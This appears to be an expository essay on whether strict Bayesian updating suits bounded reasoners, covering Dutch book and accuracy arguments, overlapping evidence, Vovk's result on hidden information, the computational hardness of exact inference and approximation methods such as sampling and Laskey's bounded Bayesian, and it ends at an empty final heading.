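# Why strict Bayesian updating may fail for bounded agents and highly capable systems

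## Bayes' rule as a rule for changing beliefs

Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree and uses probability theory to work out how a person's beliefs should fit together and how they should change. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on chance appeared in 1763, and it now has a large following in philosophy, statistics and the sciences. Most adherents accept a simple account of learning, in which a reasoner observes something, becomes certain of it, and adjusts every other belief by Bayes' rule. On the strict version of this account, no other kind of change in belief is rational.

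People have neither the time nor the memory to follow strict Bayesian updating exactly, and computers have limits too. Some critics think that even a much more powerful reasoner would have the same problem, and that the rule leaves out thinking, one of the ordinary ways in which beliefs improve. Judging these objections requires a clear understanding of the rule and its assumptions.

### Credences and conditional probability

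A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. In *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Strevens (2012) describes it as something like a level of expectation. Someone with a very low credence in rain, for example, will be surprised if it rains. He contrasts this with an older view of science, in which a scientist could only accept a theory, reject it, or do neither.

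The philosopher Frank Ramsey connected credences to bets. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.5 should gladly risk $5 to win $10 if it rains, be indifferent about risking $10, and refuse to risk $15. The connection is loose, since a person who hates gambling may turn down a bet she expects to win. Strevens therefore prefers, as Ramsey did, to treat credences as psychological states that usually show in how people bet, rather than define them as dispositions to bet.

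Credences count as probabilities if they obey three axioms. No credence is below 0. Any claim that must be true has credence 1. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their credences. It follows that the credences in a claim and in its denial add up to 1, and that if one claim entails another, the second must have at least as high a credence as the first. Philosophers call credences that obey the axioms coherent.

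Suppose that a walker is planning her way home. Let A be the claim that the river path is under water, and B the claim that it rained in the hills overnight. She spreads her credence over the four possibilities like this:

| | A | not A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| not B | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Her credence in A is 50%, the sum of the first column. She also has an opinion about A on the supposition that B is true. This is the conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), and the usual definition is a ratio:

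P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B) = 30% / 50% = 60%

If she supposes that it did not rain, the same calculation gives 20% / 50%, or 40%. She holds both conditional credences before she learns anything about the weather.

The ratio has no value when P(B) is 0, which is a problem when the conditional probability seems clear. Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* repeats an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek, in which a point is picked at random on the Earth's surface. If the point lies on the equator, the probability that it lies in the western hemisphere is surely one half, but the probability of hitting the equator exactly is 0, so the ratio gives no answer. Some Bayesians respond by taking conditional probability as the basic notion and defining ordinary probability from it. The walker's table has no zeros, so the ratio is enough for cases like hers.

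### The theorem and the rule

Two different things carry Bayes' name, and the dispute over strict updating concerns only one of them.

Bayes' theorem is a piece of algebra. The credence in "A and B" equals P(A | B) × P(B), and it also equals P(B | A) × P(A). Setting these equal and dividing by P(B) gives:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

For the walker that is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 0.6 again. P(A | B) and P(B | A) are equal here because her table is symmetrical, but they usually differ. With a fair die, the probability of an even number given a number below three is 1/2, while the probability of a number below three given an even number is 1/3. Anyone who accepts the axioms and the definition of conditional probability must accept the theorem. But every quantity in it is a credence held at the same moment, so it implies nothing about what the walker should believe tomorrow.

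Bayes' rule does concern tomorrow. Suppose that she learns that it rained, and learns nothing else. Under the rule, her new credence in A should equal her old credence in A given B:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | B)

So she moves from 50% to 60%. This step, which philosophers call conditioning or conditionalization, is a commitment beyond the mathematics. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* says that the definition of conditional probability has little significance for belief without a principle of conditionalization.

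Hanti Lin, who wrote the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, breaks the rule into steps that one can carry out on the table by hand. First set to zero every possibility that the evidence excludes, which here means the whole "not B" row. Then multiply whatever remains by a common factor, so that the total comes to 100% again. Half of the walker's credence survives, so the factor is two:

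| | A | not A |
|---|---|---|
| B | 60% | 40% |
| not B | 0% | 0% |

The probabilities of the two surviving possibilities change by a common factor because B is true in both, so learning B cannot favour either. If the walker thought "rain and a flooded path" one and a half times as likely as "rain and a dry path" before she heard the news, the news by itself gives her no reason to change that ratio.

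Bayes' rule is appealing partly because it reproduces much of good scientific practice, such as giving more weight to surprising evidence. In 1919, Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed during an eclipse that the sun deflects starlight, as Einstein's general theory of relativity entails. Suppose a physicist had beforehand assigned 10% probability to the theory, 10% to deflection with the theory false, and 80% to no deflection. Conditioning on the result eliminates the 80% and raises the theory's probability from 10% to 50%. If she had instead assigned 70% to deflection with the theory false and 20% to no deflection, the result would have surprised her less and raised the theory's probability to only 12.5%.

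Bayes' rule does not supply an agent's starting credences. After conditioning on having seen a hundred black ravens, a naturalist may become more or less confident that the next raven will be black, depending on the credences she started with. Bayesians disagree about how far reason constrains those starting credences.

Lin gives the standard norm as a requirement that credences change "by and only by conditionalization on the new evidence received". The word "only" makes the view strict, because it rules out changing credences for any other reason. A weaker view could accept that conditioning is the right response to learning that B is true and still allow other good reasons for a change of mind.

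### Five assumptions

Abram Demski, who writes on the theory of rational agents, takes strict updating apart in *Radical Probabilism*. He uses an unflattering name for the view, "dogmatic probabilism", which he takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and he finds five assumptions in it:

1. Beliefs change over time. A rational agent has one set of credences today and may have another tomorrow.
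2. Credences are coherent at each time.
3. Only observations give reasons for changing credences, where an observation is a proposition that the agent learns.
4. An observation becomes certain: once the agent has learned B, its credence in B is 1.
5. Conditional probabilities stay fixed. When the agent learns B, its credence in A given B is the same afterwards as before. Demski calls this rigidity.

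If the walker's credences are coherent, certainty and rigidity together imply Bayes' rule. After she learns B, her new credence in B is 1 and her new credence in "not B" is 0. Her new credence in A is the sum of her new credences in "A and B" and "A and not B". The second of these must be 0, since it cannot exceed her credence in "not B". Her new credence in A is therefore P_new(A and B), which equals P_new(A | B) because P_new(B) is 1. By rigidity, P_new(A | B) equals P_old(A | B). So P_new(A) = P_old(A | B), which is Bayes' rule.

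Certainty about B empties the bottom row of the table, and coherence requires the top row to sum to 100%, but a split of 90% and 10% would satisfy both conditions as well as 60% and 40%. Only rigidity preserves the old proportions. Conditioning also makes certainty permanent. Once B has credence 1, "not B" has credence 0, and multiplying 0 by any factor gives 0, so later conditioning alone cannot make the walker doubt that it rained, even if she misread the weather report.

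The assumption about observations adds that only an observation may change a credence. The other four assumptions already settle that an agent who learns B should condition on B. Suppose a walker thinks harder about how long hill water takes to reach the path, and becomes more confident that the path is under water without observing anything new in the weather or the river. On the strict view, either some hidden observation caused the change or the change is irrational. Jeffrey, whose own theory keeps only the assumptions about change over time and coherence, thought that such a change could be rational without a hidden observation.

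### Why coherence matters: the Dutch book

The best-known argument for coherence uses bets. Suppose the walker has a credence of 60% that it rained and also 60% that it did not. A bookmaker offers her two tickets for 60 cents each. One pays $1 if it rained, and the other pays $1 if it did not. She considers each ticket fair because a 60% chance of gaining 40 cents exactly balances a 40% chance of losing 60 cents, so she buys both.

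| | It rained | It did not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain | +40 cents | −60 cents |
| Ticket on no rain | −60 cents | +40 cents |
| Net result | −20 cents | −20 cents |

She has paid $1.20 for two tickets that will together pay exactly $1. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own credences, that together lose her money whatever happens. Credences that add up to less than 100% also allow a Dutch book. If she gives each side 40%, the bookmaker buys both tickets from her for 80 cents and collects $1.

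The example generalizes to any betting odds that break the axioms. Susan Vineberg's *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out a theorem that someone can always construct a set of bets at such odds with a guaranteed loss. John Kemeny and R. S. Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that no such set exists for odds that obey the axioms, given suitable limits on the bets allowed. Without the converse, a coherent agent might be just as exposed as an incoherent one, and the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to prefer coherence.

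The argument is weak as a warning about losing money, because the walker can decline to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker. Hájek has also pointed out that the same faulty credences can give her a sure gain. If she sells both tickets at 60 cents each instead of buying them, she takes in $1.20 and pays out $1. He repairs the argument by assuming that an agent accepts any bet that is fair or better than fair. Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, the two founders of this line of thought, regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. That reading answers the objections better, because the walker values at $1.20 something she could see is worth $1, whether or not anybody bets.

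The tickets test her credences at a single time, so they support only one of Demski's assumptions, coherence. A person could hold one coherent set of credences on Monday and an unrelated coherent set on Tuesday, and no bets confined to either day would guarantee her a loss. The argument that the change itself must follow Bayes' rule needs bets at more than one time. Its defenders include Simon Huttegger, who holds that conditioning is the only dynamically consistent rule for an agent that learns the truth of a factual proposition.

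### Agents with limits

The walker had four possibilities to track and could do the sums in her head. A bounded agent is a reasoner with limited time, memory or computing power, which describes every human and every machine anyone could build. Even coherence at a single time is hard for such agents.

The number 1,001 is not prime, since it equals 7 × 11 × 13. On versions of the axioms that give every necessary truth a credence of 1, the only coherent credence in "1,001 is prime" is therefore 0. A person with five seconds to answer might settle on 30%. A bookmaker who knew the factors could take her money without risk, yet 30% seems a more sensible response to what she has to go on than a blind guess of 0 or 1. Vineberg raises the same difficulty for an agent who must post odds on something she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Any figure between 0 and 1 exposes her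 to a Dutch book, whereas a guess of 0 or 1 avoids the loss if it happens to be correct. Even so, the intermediate figure may reflect her evidence better. Because she has not had time to calculate, her credence can be reasonable in the ordinary sense and still fail the test for coherence.

Lin lists three ways in which the Bayesian norms seem to ask too much of people. Credences must be exact to any number of digits. They must fit one another perfectly, and new credences must also fit the old ones and the evidence perfectly. And every logical truth must have credence 1, however hard it is to recognise. Forgetting raises another problem. In an example from William Talbott, a man is certain one evening that he is having spaghetti for dinner, but a year later he has forgotten what he ate. Conditioning never lowers a credence of 1, so the rule requires him to still be certain, though few people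 would call him irrational for forgetting.

If nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, these cases look like counterexamples to the norms. Bayesians reply that physicists learn a great deal from frictionless planes and then add the friction back step by step, and that epistemologists may be able to do the same with perfect reasoners. Another reply is that the norms may describe something worth striving for even though no one will reach it.

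Bayes' rule might be one of three things for a bounded agent. It might be a standard the agent must meet despite its current limits, in which case all actual reasoners fall short of rationality nearly all the time. It might be an ideal to approximate, in which case an agent with more time and computing power should get closer to strict updating. Or it might be the wrong standard, so that some changes of mind that break the rule are faultless and more computing power need not bring an agent closer to following it.

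## The case for strict updating and what it assumes

In 1967 Ian Hacking pointed out a gap in the Bayesian account of learning. If someone's credence in A given B is 60% on Monday and they learn B on Tuesday, their credence in A can then be 50%, or even 5%, without breaking any axiom of probability. Bayes' rule therefore needs an assumption about how credences change over time. Hacking thought the Bayesians of his day wrote as if Bayes' theorem supplied it.

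Defenders of strict updating have since tried to supply the assumption by argument. Their two best attempts appeal to betting losses and to accuracy.

### A Dutch book over time

The walker's credence in overnight rain (B) is 50%, and her credence in a flooded path (A) given rain is 60%. Suppose she does not intend to follow Bayes' rule, and the bookmaker knows that if she learns it rained, her credence in A will be 50% rather than 60%.

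On Monday he sells her two tickets. The large one costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the path is flooded, but he will refund the price if it did not rain. She thinks this is fair because the bet stands only if it rained, and she considers flooding 60% likely in that case. The small ticket costs 5 cents and pays 10 cents if it rained, which is fair at a 50% credence in rain.

On Tuesday they both learn whether it rained overnight. If it didn't, he refunds the 60 cents and she loses 5 cents on the small ticket. If it did, her credence in A is now 50%, so she considers 50 cents a fair price for the large ticket, and he buys it back.

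| | It rained | It did not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Large ticket | −10 cents | 0 |
| Small ticket | +5 cents | −5 cents |
| Net result | −5 cents | −5 cents |

She loses 5 cents either way. If she had planned to move to 70% instead, he would have bought the large ticket from her at 60 cents and sold it back at 70. He can guarantee her a loss in this way whenever the credence in A she plans to adopt on learning B differs from her old credence in A given B.

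David Lewis devised the argument, but Paul Teller first published it, in 1973. Lewis's own paper, *Why conditionalize?*, did not appear until 1999. In Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Lewis's version needs only the large ticket. The walker then breaks even if the night was dry and loses 10 cents if it rained, which Lewis called "a risk of loss uncompensated by any chance of gain". In 1987 Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that in a case like this one nobody can do the same to an agent who plans to condition.

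A sure loss from bets made at different times does not by itself show that an agent is irrational. Gallow describes an agent who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a claim is true. She then receives good evidence against the claim, lowers her confidence to 40%, and pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is false. She has now paid $1.20 for tickets that will pay exactly $1 in total, but she has done nothing wrong. The evidence might have supported the claim instead, so no one could have arranged her loss beforehand. A Dutch book over time counts against an agent only if a bookmaker who knows no more than she does could plan it in advance. To do that, the bookmaker must know what she might learn and how she would respond in each case.

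Lewis's Dutch book argument for Bayes' rule may also prove too much. A similar argument supports the reflection principle, which requires an agent to adopt any credence she learns her future self will hold, but that principle has persuasive counterexamples. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* considers whether philosophers should therefore reject all such arguments, including Lewis's. It argues that Rachael Briggs's earlier test for separating the good arguments from the bad sets too strict a standard for coherence. Defenders of Bayes' rule therefore have reason to want an argument that does not depend on bets.

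### The argument from accuracy

In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) argue for strict updating by asking which way of updating an agent should expect to leave her with the best credences. How good her credences are depends on what they are and on how the world is. The usual measure is accuracy, or closeness to the truth.

One common measure gives each credence a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A credence of 50% in A earns a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the path is flooded. A credence of 60% earns 0.16 if the path is flooded and 0.36 if it is dry. On the supposition that it rained, the walker considers flooding 60% likely, so the penalty she expects from holding 60% is:

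0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

That is slightly better than 0.25, and every other figure also does worse than 60%. By her current beliefs, she should plan to adopt 60% if she learns that it rained.

The argument depends on how inaccuracy is measured. If the penalty were the distance from the truth, without squaring, then on the same supposition a credence of x would have an expected penalty of 0.6 × (1 − x) + 0.4 × x, or 0.6 − 0.2x. This falls as x rises, so she would expect to do best by claiming to be certain of a flood. To exclude such results, the theorem requires a strictly proper measure, under which anyone with coherent credences must expect those credences to score better than any alternative. The squared penalty is strictly proper.

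Now let E₁, E₂ and so on be the propositions the agent might learn. She is certain that exactly one of them is true and that she will learn that one. An update rule U assigns a set of credences U(Eᵢ) to each. If p stands for her present credences, s for a fully specified possibility, and Acc for accuracy, the expected accuracy of the rule is:

Σᵢ Σ (over s in Eᵢ) p(s) × Acc(U(Eᵢ), s)

The rule that makes this sum largest is U(Eᵢ) = p(· | Eᵢ), which is Bayes' rule. Each Eᵢ contributes its own block to the sum, so the agent can choose the best response to each separately. Within a block, the weights p(s) are proportional to the conditional credences p(s | Eᵢ), so the best response is the credences with the highest expected accuracy according to p(· | Eᵢ). Strict propriety guarantees that these are p(· | Eᵢ) themselves. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) uses the same step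 to explain an earlier argument by Brown, in which the agent wants to maximize the utility of her later choices in general.

This argument avoids the complaint that money has nothing to do with truth, but its conclusion is weaker. The walker who sticks at 50% does not face a certain loss. If it rained and the path stayed dry, she ends up closer to the truth than if she had followed Bayes' rule. The theorem shows only that her plan was a poor one by the credences she had when she made it.

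*Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) defends a different version of the argument, first proposed in joint work with Hannes Leitgeb. It assumes that accuracy is the only fundamental source of value in credences and that the measure of accuracy is strictly proper. It also assumes that the agent should maximize a truncated expected utility, which counts only the possibilities her evidence leaves open. If she weights those possibilities by her old credences, she arrives at Bayes' rule. But the critic doubts that an agent must still use her old credences as weights, for instance when the walker has thought harder about hill water and decided that those credences were badly judged.

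### When the possible evidence overlaps

Rain and no rain form a partition because exactly one of them is true. Greaves and Wallace explicitly assume that the possible evidence forms a partition. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, adds that their argument also requires the agent to be certain that whatever she learns will be true. Together, the two conditions require her to be certain, for each thing she might learn, that she will learn it if and only if it is true.

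Ordinary learning often fails that test. In Schoenfield's example, someone is about to turn on the radio and might learn that it is raining in Singapore. It might also be raining there without her learning of it. Suppose, to put simple numbers on the case, that she will either learn of the rain or learn nothing, with these credences:

| | She learns that it is raining | She learns nothing |
|---|---|---|
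| Rain in Singapore | 25% | 25% |
| No rain in Singapore | 0% | 50% |

If she learns nothing, conditioning on what she has learned leaves her credence in rain at 50%. But her silence about Singapore is weak evidence against rain. The right-hand column holds 75% of her credence, and only 25 of those points are on rain, so one third is the better figure. On the squared measure, her expected penalty in that column is about 0.22 if she moves to one third and 0.25 if she stays at 50%.

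Schoenfield proves that, in general, an agent maximizes expected accuracy by conditioning on the fact that it has learned P, rather than on P. The two rules agree whenever the agent satisfies both conditions above, which is why the original theorem is correct for the cases it covers.

A defender can reply that the listener did learn that she heard no report, and that conditioning on this gives one third. This reply works here, but it saves the rule in every case only if each agent is certain beforehand that she will learn only about her own experience and that she will learn about every feature of it that she could. Schoenfield doubts both claims. A listener can hear a reporter speak with a British accent without noticing the accent.

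Overlapping evidence is a more serious problem for the Dutch book argument. Gallow imagines a participant in a psychology experiment who will briefly examine an object that is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. Suppose she gives each possibility a credence of one third. A truthful friend tells her that she will learn either that the object is green or that it is a sphere. Conditioning on either proposition raises her credence in a green sphere from one third to one half.

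The bookmaker can predict this. Beforehand he pays her $2 for a ticket that is worth $6 if the object is a green sphere. Afterwards he sells it back to her for $3, so she is certain to lose $1 by following Bayes' rule.

Matthias Hild and Schoenfield would have her condition on the fact that she learned "green". Suppose she thinks that a green sphere was equally likely to lead to either lesson. Then the probability of her learning "green" was one half, and the probability of her learning it from a green sphere was one sixth, so her credence in a green sphere stays at one third and the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. Gallow objects that this changes the case, because if she may become certain that she learned "green", then she has learned more than that the object is green.

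If the same participant had known that she would learn whether the object was green or blue, she would have had to condition on "green" to avoid a Dutch book. Here she must not condition on "green" if she is to avoid one, though her earlier credences and the evidence are the same. Bayes' rule depends only on those credences and that evidence, so it gives the same answer in both cases. Gallow concludes that anyone who accepts the rule without restriction must give up the premise that rational agents avoid Dutch books over time, and with it Lewis's argument.

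Lewis avoided this problem because he had in mind an idealized, superhuman subject who never mistakes his evidence and whose possible evidence always forms a partition. A bounded agent is not like that. Aaron Bronfman proposed comparing only update rules that an agent can competently carry out, because someone may learn P and be unable to tell that P is what he learned. Schoenfield warns that this produces messy rules that differ for each agent and look nothing like ordinary conditioning. She sets the proposal aside because she is studying ideal reasoners, but it may be the correct description of real ones.

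### What the bookmaker has to know

Suppose the walker example meets every assumption discussed so far, so that she could learn one of two things, exactly one of them is true, and she cannot mishear it. The bookmaker still could not have acted on Monday without knowing that she would go to 50%.

Suppose he knows only that she will reconsider if it rains and may settle on 50% or 70%. He sells her the large ticket for 60 cents. If she goes to 50%, he can buy it back and keep 10 cents. If she goes to 70%, he must either pay 70 cents to close the bet or hold it and risk paying out a dollar. If he instead bought the ticket from her on Monday, he could gain if she went to 70% but could lose if she went to 50%, so neither choice guarantees him a profit.

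*Radical Probabilism* treats this as the main flaw in the argument. A Dutch book is supposed to work without the bookmaker knowing more than the agent, since anybody can lose money to someone better informed. If the bookmaker may rely on the agent's future response, the agent must be able to foresee it too. Demski concludes that the argument applies to agents who know how they will update, and that they should plan to follow Bayes' rule if they will learn their evidence for certain. Gallow makes the related point in passing that an agent who would pick her new credences at random on learning something is not open to a Dutch book over time.

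Some defenders of conditioning include the restriction in the rule itself. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) states a norm called Plan Conditionalization. If an agent will receive evidence from a known partition, has a credence in each member, and plans what to believe on learning each one, then her plan must match her present conditional credences wherever they are defined. The norm applies only to the plan she has now, and leaves open whether she must have a plan or carry it out later.

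### Vovk's result on unannounced updates

*The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2024) gives a theorem, Proposition 2.4, on how much an onlooker can infer about an agent who has announced no rule.

In his setting, a forecaster issues probabilities each morning for every possible sequence of weather over the remaining days. Each evening everyone sees whether it rained. Under Bayes' rule, the second morning's forecast should be the first one conditioned on the first day's weather. A real forecaster has reason to depart from this, because he has also received data from weather stations around the world and may have kept processing data he already had.

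The proposition applies to any sequence of outcomes paired with any sequence of forecasts, provided every forecast gives every possibility a probability above zero. For each such record, there is a larger space of possibilities, including information that onlookers never see, in which the forecaster updated only by conditioning and the record had a nonzero probability.

The proof constructs the unseen information, and the walker's case shows how. She learned that it rained and went to 50%, although her credence in A given B had been 60%. Let H be some further fact that she might learn along with the rain, with a probability of 10% if it rained. Set the probability of a flooded path at 50% given rain and H. To keep the overall figure at 60%, set it at about 61.1% given rain without H:

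0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 61.1% = 60%

If she learned both B and H, her move to 50% followed Bayes' rule, though an onlooker who saw only the rain would have thought she was breaking the rule. Almost any other new credence can be explained the same way. Explaining a jump from 1% to 99% requires a rarer H, with a probability of about 1% or less. The explanation fails only when a credence is exactly 0 or 1, which is why Vovk requires positive forecasts.

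Lewis's theorem still stands, because his bookmaker knew that the walker would go to 50% on learning of rain and nothing else, and that knowledge rules out H. Vovk's bettor may place only bets that are fair whatever the hidden information is. If H is possible, a bookmaker who sells the large ticket at 60 cents might find that it rained without H and that the walker now values the ticket at 61.1 cents. So he can profit in the other case only by risking a loss. Vovk concludes that under these terms no forecaster can be caught in a Dutch book of Lewis's kind, even one who has no method of updating.

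A strict Bayesian could use this construction to defend any change of mind as conditioning on something that nobody else saw, even if the forecaster chose his numbers by rolling dice. The claim that all rational change comes from conditioning therefore excludes almost nothing if it is only about what a record of forecasts can look like. The proposition also doesn't support the claim as an account of how the agent reached those forecasts, because it shows only that some H would fit the record, not that the agent learned H. The walker who thought harder about hill water, for example, learned no such fact about the weather.

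Critics of Bayes' rule can't conclude from this result that every sequence of forecasts is good, either. Vovk also shows that a bettor who accepts a small risk can win heavily against some forecasters, so avoiding a guaranteed loss is a low standard.

### Whether a rational agent must have a plan

The strict Bayesian's best reply is that the agents exempted for having no plan are negligent. This reply needs the premise that ideally rational agents follow some rule for revising their beliefs, which Gallow lists when he sets out Lewis's argument. *Radical Probabilism* gives the reply at more length, in an imagined conversation between Jeffrey and a "dogmatic probabilist". The dogmatic probabilist says that a theory of rational belief should offer guidance, that guidance means a formula, and that anyone can predict what a formula will produce. He adds that some mechanism in the brain must be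 generating the updates, whether or not the person knows what it is.

Demski has Jeffrey answer that it matters a great deal whether she knows. An agent can follow a definite procedure without knowing where it will end, just as a child who has mastered long division doesn't know the answer to a problem before working it out. A bookmaker can exploit her only if he has already done the working, and losing to someone who knows something she doesn't isn't a sign of irrationality.

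I think an agent who could plan but doesn't is still open to criticism. A doctor who orders a blood test should have some idea beforehand of what a high or a low result would mean, since otherwise there is little point in ordering it. If she refuses to consider the question, she becomes harder to exploit, but only because she knows less about herself. Gallow's agent who picks credences at random is protected in the same way, and we wouldn't take him as a model. When an agent can foresee the evidence and has time to think about it, the defender of strict updating is right that she ought to have a plan, and the arguments above give her good reason to plan to follow Bayes' rule.

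But a plan for updating requires a list of what one might learn. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) identifies the assumptions behind the usual arguments, all of which Lewis accepted: the agent learns a proposition with certainty, the propositions she might learn form a partition, and she already has an opinion about each of them. A bounded agent often fails to meet the last requirement because she has never considered some of what she will learn. The statistician Michael Goldstein, whom Vovk quotes, gave the example of a doctor examining a patient. He thought it unreasonable to suppose that the possible findings could be laid out as a partition even in principle.

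The defender might suggest that the walker reserve 5% of her credence for a catch-all, "I learn something I have not thought of", and set her credence in a flooded path given the catch-all at 50%. Now a neighbour tells her that the water company opened a sluice gate above the path at midnight, a possibility she had never considered. If she conditions on the catch-all, her credence in a flooded path must be 50%, just as it would be if he had told her instead that workmen had just finished a flood wall, and 50% is not a sensible response to either report. She could do better if she had listed the gate and the wall separately, with a credence in flooding given each, but then she would not have needed the catch-all.

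In practice, she will think about sluice gates for the first time and reach a view. Demski's own example is a convincing proof that P = NP, which would settle a famous open question in computer science by showing that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Someone shown such a proof would have to work out what else to believe. The strict Bayesian can say that an ideal reasoner would have done this in advance. That may be true, but it does not help someone who has not, and neither the Dutch book nor the accuracy theorem shows that she goes wrong by thinking now. She is obliged to plan on Bayes' rule only for the evidence on her list of possibilities. She had no plan for evidence that was not on the list, or for thinking longer, so she does not break one when either changes her mind.

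## What exact updating costs and whether approximating it is enough

The walker's table had four cells but needed only three numbers, because the cells had to add up to 100%. Each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of cells, so a full distribution over n questions takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. For 30 questions, that is 1,073,741,823. Conditioning on the answer to one of them the same way would mean setting about half a billion cells to zero and rescaling the other half billion.

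*The Bayesian Network Representation*, a textbook chapter, adds that no expert could supply so many numbers. Most would be tiny and would describe combinations of events that nobody thinks about. Estimating them from records would take a ridiculous amount of data.

### What a network saves

The table shrinks a great deal if the variables affect one another only through a few others. Suppose that overnight rain has 29 visible signs, such as brown water under the bridge and wet stepping stones, and that once the walker knows whether it rained, the signs she has seen don't help her predict the rest. She then needs only the probability of rain and, for each sign, its probability given rain and given no rain. That makes 1 + 2 × 29, or 59 numbers, and she can work out any of the billion cells from them.

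A Bayesian network extends this idea to more complicated patterns. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow to each variable from those that influence it directly, which are called its parents. Each node has a small table with the variable's probabilities for every setting of its parents. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of the matching entries:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

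Computing a probability from a compact description can still be slow. The obvious way to find the probability of a flooded path given brown water is to add up the probabilities of every combination of the other variables, and 28 yes-or-no variables have 268 million combinations. Better methods take advantage of missing connections between nodes and work well on sparse networks. But Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general.

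A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in a class called NP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe there is none.

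*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that Cooper's result holds because a network can encode a logic puzzle. For example, a host with 30 possible guests might want to know whether any guest list satisfies all of her rules, such as that Ann will come only if Ben does, or that Carl and Dora cannot both come. In the network, a separate fair coin flip decides whether each guest comes. Each rule has a node that is true exactly when the flips satisfy it, and a chain of further nodes combines the rules into a single verdict. The probability that the verdict is "yes" equals the number of acceptable guest lists divided by 2³⁰, so an acceptable list exists if that probability is above zero. A fast method for exact inference would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and these puzzles are as hard as anything in NP.

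The result concerns the worst case, and exact updating is easy in many networks. In the hard cases, faster computers help little. If the running time doubles with each extra guest, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more guests in the same time.

### Treating Bayes' rule as a target

The most common response is to keep Bayes' rule as the ideal and ask bounded agents to approximate it. Lopez-Wild explains in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that the philosopher Jennifer Carr defends the study of such ideals. Carr objects that theories of bounded rationality excuse some human limits, such as slow thinking and poor memory, but not others, such as implicit bias and unreliable heuristics. She thinks this distinction is only a convention. David Thorstad replies that it is based on a person's cognitive architecture. The capacity of working memory is fixed, so it can excuse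 a failure, but the beliefs currently held there cannot.

Lopez-Wild sees a drawback in Carr's position. If the ideal is the only standard, a careful planner and someone who makes decisions by horoscope are both simply irrational. To tell them apart, a defender of the ideal needs a measure of how far each falls short, and approximation methods seem to offer one.

One such method is sampling, in which the walker simulates mornings instead of adding up every combination. She draws at random whether it rained, then draws each sign and the state of the path using the probabilities in her network. She discards the simulated mornings without brown water, and her estimate is the proportion of floods among the rest. According to *Computing Bayes* (2022), the error usually shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of draws, so four times as many draws halve it. About a hundred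 usable draws are enough to put her within 10 percentage points of the right answer 95% of the time, however many variables the network has.

Variational methods replace the hard distribution with the closest one from a simpler family. Suppose the river path and a nearby ford usually flood together. The walker's correct credences, given her evidence, are 45% that both are under water, 45% that both are dry, and 5% for each of the two mixed cases. She can handle only distributions that treat the two crossings as independent. A standard measure of the gap between a simple distribution q and the correct one p is:

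Σ q × log(q / p)

The sum runs over the four cases. In practice, statisticians maximize a related quantity, the evidence lower bound, which they can calculate without knowing p. Here two independent distributions tie for closest to p. One gives each crossing a 75% chance of flooding and the other gives each a 25% chance, but the correct figure is 50%. More computing time would reduce a sampling error, but this error remains until she uses a richer family of distributions.

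### Laskey's bounded Bayesian

Both methods assume that the walker has a complete model and lacks only the time to use it. *The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 2013) considers an agent who cannot list all her models at once. Ideally, she would forecast with a mixture of all of them, each weighted by its probability given the evidence. In practice, she can look at only two "small-world" models at a time, the one she currently uses and one alternative.

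At each step, she forecasts with her current model and then compares it with the alternative. To compare them, she multiplies each model's initial probability by the probability it gave to everything that has happened so far. She keeps the model with the higher product and picks a new alternative at random. She never has to calculate a total over all the models, because comparing two models requires only the ratio of their products.

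Laskey proves that if one of the models is correct and the search keeps returning to every model, the agent's forecasts get ever closer to those of the full mixture. In the meantime, the two sets of forecasts can be quite different. The agent may keep a poor model despite a run of contrary evidence, then suddenly drop it when the search finds a better one. Laskey compares this with Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which long periods of refinement end in sudden shifts of theory.

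The procedure requires perfect memory because each new model has to be tested against the whole past. Laskey doubts that one agent could do this. The procedure would be more practical for a group of advisers who each keep a running score of their own forecasts, and the agent would interview them one by one.

She also examines a forgetful agent, who tests two models on data from a trial period, keeps the winner, and starts again with a new rival. Suppose the path floods after 60% of wet nights, and the walker tests that figure against 40% with no initial preference. With a trial of one wet night, the wrong figure wins 40% of the time. With 25 wet nights it wins about 15% of the time, and with 101 about 2%. As long as the trial period stays fixed, the walker will sometimes abandon the right model, however long she continues.

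Longer trials make this rarer, but they also leave her stuck with a bad first guess for longer. Laskey therefore suggests starting with short trials and lengthening them. Laskey adds that forgetting may even help if the environment is slowly changing and none of the models stays right.

### How many samples to draw before acting

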